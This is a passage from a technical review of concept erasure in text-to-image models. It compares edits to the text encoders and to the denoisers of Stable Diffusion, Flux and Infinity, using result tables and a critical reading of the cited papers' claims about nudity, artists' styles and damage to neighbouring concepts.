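Such an edit could still damage images of donkeys, which look a lot like images of horses when half-formed. Amara and colleagues had called damage to similar concepts "concept entanglement", and Wang and colleagues tried to measure it before any erasure. They recorded the output of one cross-attention layer halfway through generation, for 50 prompts per concept. Their coefficient $\kappa$ is the proportion of the target's outputs that lie close to an output for some similar concept. It was 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

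They then derived a lower bound on the damage:

$$\gamma \;\ge\; \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, and $\gamma$ limits the edit's average shift in the layer's output for prompts about other concepts. $L$ limits how quickly the chance of drawing the target can change as the output moves. To reduce the chance of drawing the target from 1 to $\varepsilon$, the edit must shift the target's outputs by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Outputs for other concepts in the overlapping region shift by at least as much. The bound follows if a proportion $\kappa$ of the outputs for other concepts lie in that region.

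That last condition is hard to accept. The average weights all 64 other labels equally, and seven of them are close neighbours of horses. If only those seven overlap with horses, at most 11% of the prompts can fall in the shared region, not 81%. The argument is more plausible if it is limited to close neighbours.

The measurements partly support that narrower claim. With STEREO, concepts similar to castles kept 32% of their original rate, those similar to horses kept 15% and those similar to dogs kept 2%, so retention fell as $\kappa$ rose. But ESD preserved concepts similar to dogs best, at 94%, even though dogs had the highest $\kappa$. ESD also erased dogs less completely than STEREO did.

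The bound has no term for the component, but another measurement suggests that concepts may overlap more in the text encoder than in the denoiser. In SDXL, Wang and colleagues applied the same estimator to ten concepts in both the CLIP text vectors and the denoiser's cross-attention outputs. In the text vectors, nine of the ten overlapped completely with others in the set. In the denoiser, only horses, cars and dogs overlapped at all, with coefficients from 0.60 to 0.72. Separating a concept from its neighbours might therefore be harder when editing the encoder than when editing the denoiser. However, Wang and colleagues caution that they averaged the two kinds of vector differently, and AdvUnlearn, which edits the encoder, preserved neighbours better than several U-Net edits did.

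## Models without a separate cross-attention layer

Most comparisons between components used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has separate cross-attention layers and gets all its text vectors from one CLIP encoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, a family of image generators from Black Forest Labs, have no separate cross-attention layers and use more than one text encoder. Both replace the U-Net with a transformer. *EraseAnything*, which introduced an erasure method for these newer models, argues that this change limits how well older methods transfer.

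### One attention operation for words and image

The transformer cuts the latent into patches and treats each patch as a token. It then puts the text tokens and the image tokens into one sequence, and every token can attend to every other:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{\text{text}};Q_{\text{image}}]\,[K_{\text{text}};K_{\text{image}}]^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_{\text{text}};V_{\text{image}}]$$

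The semicolons join the two lists of tokens. Text and image tokens have separate query, key and value matrices in Flux's earlier blocks and share one set in its later blocks.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the cross-attention weights at each image position add up to one over the prompt's tokens. In joint attention, they add up to one over tokens and patches together, so an edit that lowers the weight on "cat" may move that weight to neighbouring patches that already look like a cat. The text tokens also attend to the image, so their vectors change from block to block, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser reads the same text vectors in every layer.

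These models predict a velocity, the direction in which the noisy latent should move, instead of the noise. This difference matters less for erasure, because a developer can replace the noise predictions in the ESD loss with velocity predictions.

### What "cross-attention only" can mean

The nearest equivalent to tuning the key and value matrices in cross-attention is to tune the matrices that produce keys and values for the text tokens. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) does this to run MACE on Flux. After the first block, however, the text tokens also carry information from the image, so these matrices no longer process the prompt alone. Flux's later blocks have no text-only matrices to tune.

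ESD-u is harder to adapt to Flux because its rule of tuning everything except cross-attention has no direct equivalent there. *Concept Score Relearning* approximates it by updating the attention layers, but text reaches the image through those layers, and ESD-u was designed to leave such layers unchanged. Readers therefore can't learn much about the effect of where a model is tuned from a Flux result labeled "ESD" unless the researchers list the weights they tuned.

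Another approach acts on the attention weights. *EraseAnything++* (2026) combines an ESD-style loss with a penalty on attention to the concept's token, such as "nude". It varies the token's position so that the model doesn't learn to suppress one fixed slot, and also uses the attention features of a synonym in training. The synonym may help with other names for the concept, but a description has no single token to penalize.

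There is still little evidence on these models. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (October 2026) works in cross-attention and describes its results on Flux as preliminary.

### Several encoders, several routes

Flux.1-dev, the version that most erasure researchers use, has two text encoders, T5 and CLIP. T5 is a language model that supplies a vector for each token, and these vectors enter the joint attention. CLIP supplies a single vector for the whole prompt, which the denoiser uses to rescale its features. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has three text encoders: T5 and two sizes of CLIP.

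For Flux, the earlier description of a model as two functions in sequence becomes

$$M(p) = G\big(\tau_{\text{CLIP}}(p),\ \tau_{\text{T5}}(p)\big)$$

In a model that uses both CLIP and T5, two prompts are certain to give the same image from the same noise only if each encoder produces the same output for both. If an edit gives "Grumpy Cat" the same CLIP vector as "cat", the denoiser still receives T5's original vectors for "Grumpy Cat" and can use them to draw that cat.

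CLIP's training on images and their captions was one reason to expect an encoder edit to extend to new wording. That reason is weaker for T5, which learned from text alone by filling in missing passages. T5 may well give paraphrases similar representations, but results from CLIP can't establish that. T5 also spreads a concept more widely through the prompt than CLIP does. As Farashah and colleagues point out, every position in T5 can attend to every other, so even words before "nude" can carry traces of it.

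### An edited CLIP encoder in Flux

Lee and colleagues tested changing only one of the two routes. They replaced Flux.1-dev's CLIP encoder with the one HiRM-R had edited to erase nudity, and left T5 and the denoiser unchanged. For comparison, they fine-tuned Flux itself with ESD and with Concept Ablation (Kumari and colleagues' method), tuning the same modules as *EraseAnything*. All the models then generated images from the I2P prompts, most of which don't mention nudity.

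| Method | What it changes in Flux | Nude images | Share of the original rate | Share on Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | Denoiser | 1.83% | 41% | 6% |
| EraseAnything | Denoiser | 2.64% | 59% | not tested |
| ESD | Denoiser | 2.93% | 65% | 21% |
| HiRM-R | CLIP encoder | 3.23% | 72% | 5% |
| UCE | Denoiser | 3.27% | 73% | 5% |
| Diff-QuickFix | CLIP encoder | 4.44% | 99% | 11% |

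The original Flux model produced nude images for 4.49% of the I2P prompts. The swap lowered this to 3.23%, a reduction of 28%. Lee and colleagues describe the reduction as nearly 50%, which is closer to the result on their attack prompts than to the result on I2P.

HiRM-R's share rose from 5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 72% on Flux, which would be expected if T5 were still supplying the concept. But UCE's share rose at least as much even though UCE edits the denoiser, so something else must have made erasure look weaker on Flux. The original Flux model generates nudity from these prompts only about a quarter as often as Stable Diffusion 1.4 does, and the prompts that still produce it may be the hardest to block.

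False alarms could also inflate the shares. Farashah and colleagues found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs among the Flux pictures that NudeNet flagged after their edit. They suggest that Flux's realistic skin may trigger the detector. The lowest rate that Lee and colleagues recorded on Flux was 1.11%, from a model with both the encoder and the denoiser edited. If false alarms are equally common in every model, they can't account for more than 1.11 points of any model's rate. Subtracting 1.11 points from both the original rate and HiRM-R's still leaves a share of 63%, so false alarms alone don't explain the weak result.

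In the middle of the table, HiRM-R produced about 152 nude images, UCE 154 and ESD 138, differences small enough that a different random seed might reverse the ranking. The gap between ESD and Concept Ablation is larger, at about 52 images. Since both methods tuned the same modules, the difference must come from another part of the training, such as the objective. Concept Ablation did reduce quality slightly more, with a CLIP score of 0.302 on ordinary captions, compared with 0.307 for ESD and 0.308 for the original model and HiRM-R. In the sample images, all three methods trained on Flux often changed the background and composition, while the encoder swap mostly preserved the scene.

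Diff-QuickFix had almost no effect on Flux, although it edits the same block of the same encoder as HiRM. Flux takes only the summary vector from CLIP, which comes from the end-of-text position. HiRM's loss covers every position, including that one, which may be why HiRM still has some effect on Flux.

### Editing the encoder and the denoiser together

If the two edits block different prompts, combining them should remove more nudity than either does alone. Lee and colleagues put the HiRM-R encoder into each of the three Flux models whose denoisers they had trained:

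| Denoiser edit | Alone | With HiRM-R | Expected if the edits act independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2.93% | 2.51% | 2.11% |
| EraseAnything | 2.64% | 1.57% | 1.90% |
| Concept Ablation | 1.83% | 1.11% | 1.32% |

The last column multiplies each denoiser edit's rate by 0.72, the share of nudity that HiRM-R left on its own. On I2P, two of the combinations did slightly better than this estimate for independent edits and the ESD combination did slightly worse, with gaps of only 10 to 19 images. Lee and colleagues call the combinations synergistic, but the encoder edit removed roughly the same fraction of nudity whether or not the denoiser had also been edited. That additional removal is useful to developers because CLIP scores on ordinary captions fell by at most 0.001. The results are weaker evidence that the two locations complement each other, because two different edits to the same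 denoiser might combine just as well, which Lee and colleagues didn't test.

CLIP scores can also fail to reflect the damage from combining edits. When Lee and colleagues combined HiRM-S with the U-Net edited to erase 50 celebrities, the CLIP score barely changed, but recognition of the celebrities who were not meant to be erased fell from 88.5% to 79.3%.

### Editing all the encoders

Farashah and colleagues went beyond the CLIP swap by also editing T5. They applied TEA to all three text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, training a separate discriminator for each. They then loaded the edited T5 and the smaller of the two edited CLIP encoders, without further training, into Flux.1-dev, which uses encoders of the same design.

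Comparing nudity erasure on the two models would be a good test of whether the T5 route matters for ordinary wording, but the only nudity tests run on both models used attack prompts. The I2P result comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone.

The available results for ordinary prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 concern artists' styles. Farashah and colleagues compared TEA with DES and SAFREE, which adjusts the prompt's vectors during generation without changing any weights. They measured how much each method changed the images using LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is 0 for identical images. A good edit changes images in the erased artist's style a lot and images in other artists' styles very little.

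| Method | Van Gogh erased: his style / others | Kelly McKernan erased: her style / others |
|---|---|---|
| TEA | 0.46 / 0.26 | 0.39 / 0.30 |
| DES | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.41 / 0.40 |
| SAFREE | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.35 / 0.34 |

TEA was the most selective of the three for both artists. For Van Gogh, the gap between the two distances was 0.20, close to the 0.22 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For McKernan, a contemporary illustrator, the gap shrank from 0.16 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.09. But the prompts refer to the artist, so they don't test descriptions of the style. A large distance also shows only that a picture changed, which could mean it lost the style or got worse.

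TEA also did somewhat more damage on the newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5. It lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions by 1.12 points (the original model scores 32.25), compared with 0.73 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. DES lowered the score by only 0.13 on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Researchers could measure how much of a concept passes through each encoder by editing CLIP alone, T5 alone, and both together with the same objective, then running all three edited models on the same descriptions.

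### Descriptions on Flux

One Flux experiment does include prompts that leave out the concept's name. *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* (Schechter, Gal and colleagues, 2026) keeps all of Flux's weights frozen and adds one artificial token to the attention in each layer. Training adjusts this token's key so that image patches attend to it instead of the concept's name. During image generation, the token's value comes from a harmless substitute, such as "hammer" for "chain saw", and the model draws the substitute instead.

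Each concept had ten training prompts, all containing its name. For objects and characters, eight of the ten test prompts also named the concept, and two described it without naming it, as in "A masked hero scaling a wall" for Spider-Man. In the sample images, the erasure extends to several descriptions, including one of a chain saw as a petrol-powered tool with a chain of metal teeth.

Erasure may extend to prompts that never name the concept because attention compares the added key with queries from the image. A patch that starts to look like a chain saw could therefore attend to that key even if the prompt never uses the word. But the supplement to *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* doesn't report a separate score for prompts that describe the concept without naming it. These make up a fifth of the prompts for each object or character, so a method that failed on all of them could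 still succeed on 80% of the set. The method also leaves the existing weights unchanged, so its results can't show which of those weights a developer should tune.

### ESD-x and ESD-u in an autoregressive model

Some newer generators do keep cross-attention separate, which allows a comparison of ESD-x and ESD-u outside the diffusion family. In *SACE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both versions on Infinity-8B, a visual autoregressive model. It starts with a single token for the whole picture, then predicts finer and finer grids of tokens, each adding detail to the last. The setup illustrated in the paper uses ten grids.

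Applying ESD's objective to every grid made the images incoherent, so training was limited to the first, single-token stage. An analysis of one prompt had shown that attention to the word "nude" was concentrated in that stage, with almost none later. The loss shifts the model's token scores under the concept prompt toward its scores under a neutral prompt. ESD-x tunes the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u tunes the self-attention and feed-forward layers.

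| Test | Original | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, prompts containing "nude" (human judges) | 97.7% | 7.2% (7%) | 81.7% (84%) |
| Nudity, I2P prompts (detector) | 3.85% | 1.25% (32%) | 4.68% (122%) |
| Van Gogh's style | 64% | 48% (75%) | 20% (31%) |
| Church | 97% | 93% (96%) | 98% (101%) |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD-u left about half as much nudity as ESD-x on I2P. The order reversed on Infinity, where ESD-x removed about two-thirds of the nudity and ESD-u produced slightly more than the original model. Gandikota and colleagues recommended ESD-u for nudity, and ESD-x for styles because it interferes less with other artists. But on Infinity, ESD-u erased Van Gogh's style more effectively than ESD-x, though it severely damaged image quality, raising FID from 25.3 to 88.1.

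ESD-x's success with nudity is also partly due to damage to the model. Its CLIP score fell from 31.6 to 27.1 and its FID doubled to 52.2. On I2P, detections of exposed breasts and genitals fell to 27% of the original count, but detections of feet, bellies and armpits fell almost as far, to 33%. Putting clothes on people would hide some bellies too, but a fall that large wasn't necessary, since Yang and colleagues' own method cut the sensitive detections to 25% and kept 71% of the others. Their method also tunes cross-attention, specifically the query matrices, and adds a loss that preserves the model's output for neutral prompts.

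The reversal is weak evidence against ESD-u in general. ESD-u failed even when the prompt contained the word "nude", so its I2P result can't show how far a working erasure would extend. Yang and colleagues also chose a separate strength for each edit at generation time. The strengths were similar for nudity (5 for ESD-x and 4 for ESD-u) but not for churches (5 and 1).

The training stage may matter most. ESD-u is supposed to generalise because it learns from partly formed images of the concept. Infinity's first stage has no such images, only a starting vector that the model computes from the text, so ESD-u had no image features to learn from in this experiment.
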